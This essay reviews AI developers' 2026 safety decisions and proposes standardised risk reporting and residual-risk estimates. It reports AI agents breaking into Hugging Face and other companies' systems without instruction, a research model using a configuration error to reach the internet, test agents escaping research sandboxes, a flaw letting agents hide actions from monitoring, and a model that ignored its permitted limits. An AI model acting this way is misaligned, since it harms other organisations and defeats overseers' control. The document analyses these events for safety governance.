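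Both checks on behaviour ended before 2026, when developers first had to decide in public whether to stop work on a model because of its risks. The record of those decisions comes mostly from company statements and news reports, and it is clearest for Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally said that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Under the new version, the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge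 as competition heats up*.

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing while careless developers continued could make the world less safe. The careless developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed the lack of federal regulation. It had hoped that policies like its own would become an industry standard and then law, but this had only partly happened.

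The argument about competitors is reasonable, and it describes the same collective-action problem that makes competitive dynamics such a severe risk in the MIT ratings. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, so it could have made the argument then. Any other developer can make it too, and if they all do, none will ever pause. The argument also depends on the developer being right about how careful it is.

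Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, because he knows their song will impair his judgement. A pledge to pause similarly binds a company in advance, since the company is least able to judge a model's risks fairly when the model is nearly finished and competitors are close behind.

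The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly ignoring the old policy. But he argues that people had relied on the promises, and that withdrawing them makes future agreements between developers, or between developers and governments, harder to trust. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic, believes that the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that ambitious goals work better.

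Both could be right. A rule written in 2023 could easily be wrong about which models would be dangerous, and Anthropic says the level of risk has proved hard to establish, particularly in biology. That is a good reason to rewrite a threshold but a weaker one to remove the duty to stop, because uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous doesn't make it safer to continue.

The new policy does contain commitments that outsiders can track. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals with deadlines, and risk reports that outside experts are supposed to review. One goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to build an internal system for finding ways around Anthropic's filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons. The system had to match everything found by the hundreds of people whom Anthropic rewards for reporting such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026)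 records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026.

Anthropic says it met this commitment almost three months early, on one of the risks that most worried the MIT panel. But it judged its own success, and it can change its goals, although it keeps a public archive of the old versions. Missing a goal also has no automatic consequence, whereas the old policy required training to stop if safeguards were inadequate.

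### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. That summer, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, as Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reports.

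The incident did little harm compared with the catastrophes in the MIT survey. It is still a useful test of OpenAI's published commitments because it combined skill at cyberattacks with a model acting without permission, and the company's framework addresses both dangers.

The framework's strictest rules did not apply because OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. OpenAI's safeguards for released products were not protecting the environment in which the agents ran, though the company believes, based on later tests, that they would have prevented the incident. OpenAI also admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring all of its training and internal use of models with tools. It had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous.

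It is hard to tell whether this broke a commitment, because the framework requires safeguards against misalignment for models rated "High" but does not specify how well they must work. OpenAI could have complied with the text and still let its agents attack another company. Either way, the incident shows that a developer can have an effective safeguard and fail to use it where it is needed.

OpenAI's response went further than its framework required. Immediately after the incident, it stopped its research systems from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and later restored this work piece by piece. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time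 OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

Anthropic also slowed down that summer. It wrote in a post at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These steps also followed break-ins by its own models, and its published policy no longer required such steps.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

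While OpenAI was still dealing with the incident, it found that a new model, Astra, might be far better at hacking than its predecessors. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's independent activity.

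OpenAI's delay of Astra is the clearest case so far of a published rule forcing a developer to slow down. The framework required OpenAI to hold back development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and Fortune describes the rule the same way. OpenAI could have used uncertainty about the model's capabilities as an excuse to keep testing, but it acted as soon as it suspected that the model had reached the threshold, more than three weeks before it confirmed this.

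But OpenAI continued some of the work on Astra. That is consistent with the rule if this work was already safe enough, which only OpenAI could judge. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, when it decided that its new requirements were in place.

The company's explanations make it hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to the rule. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. But Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* reports that Mia Glaese, whom it describes as OpenAI's head of research, told reporters that everything the company was doing was intended to prevent a similar incident. Most plausibly, the two-week training pause was mainly a response to the incident, since OpenAI later described it that way,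 and the restrictions on Astra were a response to the threshold.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and announced that Astra was nevertheless safe enough to release. It initially let only a small group of testers use Astra's most dangerous capability, advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend access to more people who defend computer systems. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said in August that he wanted to make Astra generally available because he did not think it wise to "keep powerful models to a chosen few".

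Releasing a model but limiting a dangerous ability is a sensible response if the limits hold. OpenAI reported that, in tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try more than once, though. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Astra has further safeguards, such as filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, so the real chance should be lower.

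OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI had worked on the fault behind the Hugging Face incident, but it can't rule out rare failures. A model that behaved well in 100 tests in a row could still misbehave up to about 3% of the time, and a company may run its agents thousands of times a day.

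OpenAI set the threshold, tested the model against it, designed the safeguards and decided they were good enough. It promised to let government agencies and outside safety organisations test Astra, which is more of an outside check than the two-week pause had. But it had a strong commercial reason to release the model, and only 25 days passed between its first warning and its decision that the safeguards were sufficient.

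OpenAI also announced in August that it would revise its framework, less than two weeks after the Critical rule first became relevant. It says it wants the framework to cover training as well as release, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. The new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The revision will strengthen OpenAI's commitments if it still requires the company to hold back a Critical model. Dropping that requirement would weaken them, as Anthropic did when it removed a similar commitment in February.

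### A second pause and a shelved model

The August improvements did not prevent an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

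That exercise uncovered real faults, and OpenAI published some of them, which is good reason to think the pause was more than a gesture. One fault was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. But the faults also show that OpenAI had been training very capable models in an environment they could have escaped, even after a first pause meant to make it safe.

The outside evidence is mixed. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI safety, had carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in 2026. On 22 October they reported several new vulnerabilities, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. Their report revealed problems that OpenAI might otherwise have kept to itself. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had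 since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products, but three weeks after training resumed they had not verified the fixes.

At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was allowed to do. A safety policy should produce decisions like this, because the company held the model back after its own tests, before the model had harmed any customers. It is unclear whether the framework required this or managers decided that the model wasn't good enough. An agent that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have had both safety and commercial reasons to shelve it.

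### Anthropic slows down without a rule

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve its alignment work.

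The delay pushed the start from November to January, and Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to safety projects, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. It will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could get longer.

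Amodei says that no security incident, or credible fear of one, led to the delay. If so, the delay differs from most of the year's other pauses, although Anthropic's own models had broken into other companies' systems only months earlier. The delay also protects the model weights, and companies had shown less progress on protecting weights than on any other commitment in the White House study.

The delay is hard to square with Anthropic's argument for the February rewrite, which was that it made little sense to promise to stop while competitors continued. Nine months later, it slowed down without any promise from them. Defenders can argue that this proves the old pledge was unnecessary, since Anthropic acts responsibly without it. Critics can argue that it proves Anthropic could have kept the pledge. I think the critics are only partly right, because a six-week delay sets a company back much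 less than a pause with no end date. Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks and all of it in three months.

Outsiders will find the delay in training hard to check, because they can't see when Anthropic would otherwise have started. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, who could confirm the delay if their agreement lets them publish what they see. The pause in releases is easier to check, but only if Anthropic explains what counts as a new advanced model. Scripps News points out that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its most capable ones.

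### Did the responses grow with the risk?

The table lists the main decisions of 2026.

| Decision | Did a published rule require it? | Before or after an incident? | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge (February) | No | Before the summer's break-ins | Yes, both versions are public |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (summer) | No known rule | After Hugging Face | Only through OpenAI's account |
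| OpenAI restricts work on Astra (August) | Yes | After Hugging Face, but Astra took no part in it | Partly, since OpenAI promised outside tests |
| Anthropic halts cyber evaluations and riskier training (summer) | No known rule | After break-ins by its models | Only through Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI limits access to Astra's hacking skills (September) | Safeguards yes, this form of them no | Before any known attack with Astra | Users can see the limits, but not whether they are sufficient |
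| OpenAI pauses training for 11 days (September) | No known rule | After a model reached the internet | Partly, but reviewers had not verified the fixes |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Unclear | After poor internal tests, before release | Only that the model didn't appear |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | No | No incident led to it, according to Amodei | Possibly, through embedded evaluators |

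On a favourable reading, developers responded more strongly as the danger became clearer. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI had never paused development over safety. Within about three months it had paused training twice, restricted its most capable model and shelved the next one. Anthropic then accepted a delay of at least six weeks despite close competition. These decisions cost money, and companies that only wanted to look responsible could have published more principles instead.

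This reading also explains why few of the decisions followed from a rule. The rules depended on capability thresholds, and the Hugging Face incident happened before OpenAI had determined that any of its models reached the highest one. A company that did only what its framework required could have continued training the next day. Developers need some discretion because nobody can list every warning sign in advance.

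On a less favourable reading, the companies acted late and kept control of how much to do. OpenAI already had safeguards that it believes would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but it extended its monitoring only afterwards. Each company decided for itself when its pause should end. Anthropic had removed the most explicit promise to stop from its policy five months before the summer's incidents. A company that slows down by choice can decide not to when a competitor is ahead or investors are impatient. Anthropic listed its shares eleven days before announcing its delay, so it now has many more investors to satisfy.

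The two readings share most of the facts but differ on what the companies will do when caution requires a bigger sacrifice. The pauses of known length lasted between 11 days and about six weeks. They show that developers will accept delays of weeks, but not that a developer would give up its lead, which the old Anthropic pledge could have required. On the present evidence, each reading is partly right, because the companies responded to danger but mostly waited for it to appear. Waiting is tolerable when the first sign of danger is a break-in at another company, but it would be a terrible policy for biological weapons, because the first incident could be the catastrophe.

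A few weeks' delay also does nothing about the concentration of power, and it reduces competitive dynamics only if other developers slow down too. Neither company's 2026 decisions required its competitors to do so.

Both companies now say they want shared rules. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and complained that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Shared rules would remove much of the excuse Anthropic gave in February.

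But OpenAI's proposal has the same weakness as its framework, because outsiders can't yet check the measurements. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the figures are hard to compare between developers and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, so nobody else can verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It plans to start training its delayed model at around the same time.

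## What would companies have to publish for a fair comparison?

Most companies describe their mitigations without stating which risks those mitigations address, so researchers can't compare responses risk by risk. Saeri and colleagues therefore recommend asking every company to report on a standard set of AI risks. Companies would also report on risks that depend on their sector and their role in the AI ecosystem, such as building models, supplying computing power or using other companies' systems. For each risk, a company would state whether it faces the risk and which mitigations address it.

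Companies need the tailored part because the same model can cause different harms in different uses. Saeri and colleagues describe a hospital and a retailer that use the same image-recognition model. The hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer and could harm patients if the model is less accurate for darker skin. The retailer uses it to process returned goods and could lose money to fraudsters who exploit its weaknesses. Under the proposal, the hospital would presumably report on unequal performance and the retailer on security vulnerabilities. The developer, which alone controls training, would presumably report on both.

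A required answer would also remove much of the guesswork about why a company doesn't mention a risk, because a company that doesn't face the risk could say so and give a reason that readers can check. None of the 200 companies in the MIT study acknowledged power centralization. Most could fairly answer in one line that they contribute little to it, but Alphabet and Meta would have to write more.

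### What climate reporting has achieved

The proposal follows the history of climate reporting. Companies first reported their emissions in inconsistent formats, and researchers collected and compared the results. In 2017, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, which international financial regulators had set up, recommended a common framework. International sustainability standards now include the task force's recommendations, and some countries have made those standards mandatory. Saeri and colleagues place AI at the start of the same process and present their own study as the stage of collecting and comparing.

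To report its emissions, a company multiplies the fuel it burned and the electricity it bought by standard figures for the gases released. It then converts the result into tonnes of carbon dioxide, counting a tonne of methane, for instance, as roughly 28. The company lists its own emissions separately from those of the energy it buys and those of its suppliers and customers.

Some evidence suggests that requiring companies to publish information changes what they do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study by Downar and colleagues (2021) of a British rule that made listed companies report emissions in their annual reports. These companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. That is a substantial effect for a rule that only required publication, but global emissions have continued to rise. Mandatory reporting isn't guaranteed, either. The US Securities and Exchange Commission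 adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024 and stopped defending it in court a year later.

The 8% is also weaker support for the AI proposal than it looks, because it doesn't show that descriptions change behaviour. The British rule, which dates from 2013, four years before the task force's recommendations, required companies to report a quantity. The AI proposal asks companies to describe risks and mitigations, which is closer to what the task force recommended.

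AI safety reporting has no standard unit comparable to the tonne of carbon dioxide. An auditor can check a company's reported emissions against its fuel bills, but has no similar record for checking a statement such as "we take bias seriously". Much of the harm from a general-purpose model also happens when customers use it, which makes it difficult for the developer to measure. Companies have the same problem with the emissions of their suppliers and customers, which are the hardest for them to measure.

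### A fixed list or each company's own judgement

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft for testing, adds questions about AI to the financial and sustainability standards that companies already use, instead of creating a new standard. Companies would disclose only material information, meaning information that could influence the decisions of a report's main readers. They would disregard any requirement that produced immaterial information, because unnecessary detail in long reports can hide what matters. Harm to the public can still count as material, because the main readers of a sustainability report include governments and civil society groups.

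This makes companies harder to compare because each one decides what is material. If a bank leaves out fraud, readers can't tell whether it judged fraud unimportant or never considered it. Companies' current choices aren't encouraging. In the review of 50 companies by Partnership on AI (2025), 84% disclosed the risk of breaking laws or incurring liability and 80% disclosed the risk of security breaches, data loss or system failure, both of which threaten the company itself. While 82% of the companies covered the legal risk in financial reports, none covered it in a report about AI.

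But some of the draft's questions would improve the MIT proposal. Partnership on AI suggests that companies explain how they track whether their measures work, and that they separate the risks they can mitigate from those that require action by vendors, customers or governments. A developer could then explain why it does little about competitive dynamics, and readers could judge the reason. Combining a fixed list of risks with these questions would allow a better comparison than either proposal alone.

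### A shared vocabulary for mitigations

Along with a standard list of risks, companies would need a standard vocabulary for what they do about them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative presents PRIMER on its website as a shared standard for reporting mitigations. Its *About Us* page describes the aim of this work as a common language and taxonomy, so that people can compare responses and match them to specific risks. The group's earlier taxonomy, in *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, sorts mitigations by type of action, such as access management or staged deployment, rather than by the risk they address.

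The following invented entry shows roughly what a comparison would need from a developer.

| Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Which risk does the measure address? | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| What does the company do? | A filter blocks requests for help with writing malware |
| Where does the measure apply? | All models on public sale, but not models that staff use internally |
| How well does it work? | Outside testers got past the filter in 80 of 2,000 attempts |
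| What has changed since last year? | Testers succeeded in 180 of 2,000 attempts |
| How much risk remains? | An estimate with a range and the assumptions behind it |

The third answer would have been useful before the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's safeguards on its released products didn't protect the environment where its agents were running. The fourth and fifth answers let a reader tell a working filter from one that a company has only promised.

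If companies name the risk each measure addresses, researchers no longer have to guess it from a vague passage. But companies would have a reason to link each measure to as many risks as possible. A developer might list the malware filter under fraud, privacy and misalignment as well, and a shared vocabulary would make the exaggerated list look systematic. The standard should therefore require evidence for each link, so that a filter counts as a measure against fraud only if someone has tested it on fraud.

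Credo AI, which sells tools for governing AI, has already made such links. It drew on the MIT lists to build a framework that connects more than 100 regulations, 80 risk scenarios and 100 controls. The framework shows that a company can link risks to controls, but not that the controls reduce the risks.

### From a threat to an estimate of harm

Even with perfect labels, a count of mitigations would give a malware filter and a complaints form equal weight. Estimating how much harm each prevents would make them comparable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make such estimates. The team works at SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study of twelve safety frameworks, and tested the method mainly on cyberattacks.

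They begin by choosing scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of these give 560 combinations, so they discard implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems. They then break each scenario into numbers that experts can estimate:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. The table applies the method to criminals who lock hospitals' files and demand a ransom. All the numbers are invented.

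| | Little or no AI | AI without safeguards | AI with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million | $6 million | $6 million |
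| Successful attacks per year | 12 | 43 | 24 |
| Expected harm per year | $60 million | $259 million | $144 million |

The criminals' access to the model raises no input by more than half, but the increases together more than quadruple the expected harm. The safeguards remove $115 million of harm a year, leaving $84 million above the level without AI as the model's residual risk. Readers can compare these figures with another developer's, with the cost of the safeguards, or with a limit on acceptable risk.

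The first column matters for a fair comparison because several developers compare their risk only with their competitors', while Murray and colleagues use a baseline of attackers who make little or no use of AI.

Filling in the second column is the hardest part, because there is little data on attacks that AI made possible. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They ask experts to imagine a model that reliably solves every task up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete a given step of the attack. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, so that they can estimate the likelihood for any model from its test score. The experts revise their answers after a discussion, much as in a Delphi study. For every number, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values,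 and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. A computer then draws random values from these ranges many thousands of times to produce a range for the total.

### How uncertain would the estimates be?

If each of the six inputs in the last column could be half or twice the best guess, and the errors are independent, the total expected harm could plausibly be anything from about $26 million to $790 million a year, a thirtyfold range. The range is wider still if the experts make the same kind of mistake throughout, for example by overestimating criminals.

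The reduction from the safeguards is less uncertain. In the example, the safeguards change only the number of attempts and the chance of spreading through the network, so the other four inputs cancel out when we compare the last two columns. If the two changed inputs are right, the safeguards cut expected harm by 44%, whatever the values of the other four. So a developer could defend a claim about how much its safeguards help even with little idea how many criminals there are.

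A developer could report a low residual risk simply by assuming few attackers. To make developers comparable, a reporting standard would also need to set the same scenarios, number of attackers and damage per attack for everyone. Developers would then supply only the numbers that depend on their own models and safeguards.

The experts may also be wrong about how test scores translate into attacks. In one check, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent a cybersecurity expert to review. He objected to all three, which is reassuring, but the check used only one expert, and cybersecurity is the field with the most data. The benchmarks also soon stop being useful, because a test that every new model passes can't distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one.

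The method also suits only some risks. Murray and colleagues intend it for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and don't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market. Power centralization is probably a diffuse harm too. The units also differ, because a model of cyberattacks measures harm in dollars and a model of biological weapons would naturally measure it in deaths. Regulators routinely put a money value on preventing a death, so deaths can be converted into dollars, but someone would have to choose the rate.

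Residual-risk estimates would give a common unit for the dangers that safety frameworks already cover, but would do little for the risks those frameworks omit. The estimates are still worth publishing, because the alternative is a word such as "low", which is just as uncertain but doesn't show it. People can also notice when a numerical forecast turns out to be wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and the damage stays the same, its makers can see that it needs correcting.

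### What existing rules require

Several laws and codes already make frontier developers report on their risks, but they differ in who gets to read the reports.

| Rule | Date | What developers disclose | Does it allow a comparison risk by risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Legal duties behind it began in August 2025 | Framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office; summaries to the public where necessary | For the regulator, on four or more risks; for the public, hardly |
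| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Framework and a report with each new frontier model to the public; summaries of risks from internal use to the state | Partly, for catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Largely the same kind of information | Partly, for catastrophic risks |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Adds an outside check | Makes answers more reliable, without covering gradual harms |
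| Hiroshima reporting framework | Since February 2025, voluntary | Answers to 39 questions, to the public | No |

The EU code requires the most useful information. Its signatories must set measurable limits on acceptable risk, so the AI Office could in principle check whether a company's residual risk is within those limits. But the public sees at most a summary, from which developers can remove sensitive details.

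SB 53 requires more public disclosure. When developers release a new frontier model, they must publicly summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators took part. Researchers can use this to compare what developers do about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the law doesn't impose a common format, so one developer may report how often testers got past its filter while another reports only that it has a filter. The American laws cover only sudden large-scale harm, so even full compliance with all of them would reveal nothing about power centralization, false information or unemployment.

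The rules come closest to requiring estimates of residual risk for models that developers use internally. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* explains that the Californian, New York and EU rules all call for reports on internal use that describe safeguards and any residual risks, and it proposes one format that would satisfy all three. That format is a promising basis for a common standard. Reports on internal use matter because events in 2026 showed that it can be as dangerous as release. But in California these reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not the public, and a developer can describe a residual risk without giving a number.

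Developers also currently judge for themselves whether they have met their commitments, a weakness that audits would address. Illinois's annual audits could establish whether a filter exists and performs as described. But without a standard list of risks to check against, an auditor can't easily judge whether a company chose the right ones to work on.

The Hiroshima framework covers the widest range of organisations. The G7 group of large democracies created it, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs it. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), 24 organisations had submitted reports by late November 2025, nine of them from Japan and seven from the United States. The questions are open-ended, and the reports range from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described their practices across the whole company, ten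 combined this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as companies that use AI. Several marked questions "not applicable".

This freedom helped a varied group take part, but it makes the answers hard to compare, as Bogen and colleagues point out. The questions are also organised by type of practice rather than type of risk. OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* draws preliminary insights from 20 of the submissions under headings such as risk management, transparency, governance and content authentication. Readers can learn from such an analysis how organisations test their systems in general, but not which organisation does the most about fraud. A second version of the framework appeared in May 2026, but according to Saeri and colleagues it still doesn't link risks to mitigations.

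The rules in the table require very little of companies that aren't frontier developers. A hospital chain or a bank could comply with all of them without publishing anything. The EU's AI Act makes companies notify people in certain situations and give technical documents to regulators, but Saeri and colleagues note that it doesn't require them to report the AI risks they face or create. In the United States, an advisory committee to the SEC called companies' disclosures about AI risk "uneven and inconsistent".

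### Objections to standard reporting

Companies would have to pay for all this, and Murray and colleagues admit that detailed risk models can quickly become prohibitively expensive. A retailer shouldn't have to convene a panel of experts for each of 24 risks. But most of the proposal would cost much less. Three of the organisations that submitted Hiroshima reports had fewer than ten employees, so a company worth billions of dollars can evidently afford to answer a few dozen questions. It makes sense to ask every large company for the short entries and only frontier developers for numerical estimates. Shared scenarios would reduce those developers' costs, since they wouldn't each have to estimate the number of criminals.

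A company's lawyers may worry about these disclosures more than its accountants do. If a company publishes an estimate that its product causes $84 million of harm a year, future plaintiffs could use it against the company, and a company that describes a safeguard may be sued when the safeguard fails. Vague warnings, which the Autonomy Institute sees as a legal shield, don't always protect companies. Investors sued Facebook, now Meta, for presenting the misuse of users' data as something that might happen when it already had, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court let the case continue. Exaggeration is also risky. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* describes how the SEC has warned and punished companies over misleading claims about AI.

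Lawmakers could shield companies from liability for risk estimates they make honestly and on reasonable grounds. American securities law already does something similar for forecasts, and SB 53 makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The protection should cover only the estimate. If it also covered harm from the product, a company could publish a high risk estimate, release the product anyway and avoid liability for the harm.

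Attackers could also learn from the reports. A risk model is especially sensitive because it is meant to identify the steps that limit an attack, and a detailed one for biological weapons would show a terrorist where to get help. Developers can publish the total and the range while giving the steps only to regulators and auditors. SB 53 already lets them remove details for security reasons, as long as they describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it. Outsiders can't then check the total themselves, so this arrangement depends on competent auditors who don't rely on the developer's goodwill.

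The objection that companies would write to satisfy the measure is harder to answer. If researchers ranked companies by how many risks they acknowledged, every company would soon acknowledge all 24, and the count would no longer distinguish between them. When University of Tokyo researchers interviewed organisations that had submitted Hiroshima reports, some objected to the idea of ranking or scoring them. A company that expects a score has less reason to admit that its filter fails 4% of the time, especially if a competitor has never tested its own.

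Companies face the same temptation when they report emissions, but they have few ways to report lower emissions other than burning less fuel or committing fraud. AI reporting should rely as far as possible on answers that are similarly hard to improve without reducing the risk. A company can acknowledge a risk without doing anything about it, but to lower the rate at which outside testers get past a safeguard, it usually has to improve the safeguard, provided that it doesn't choose the testers or the test. An untested safeguard should also score worse than one with a published failure rate, or companies will learn not to test.
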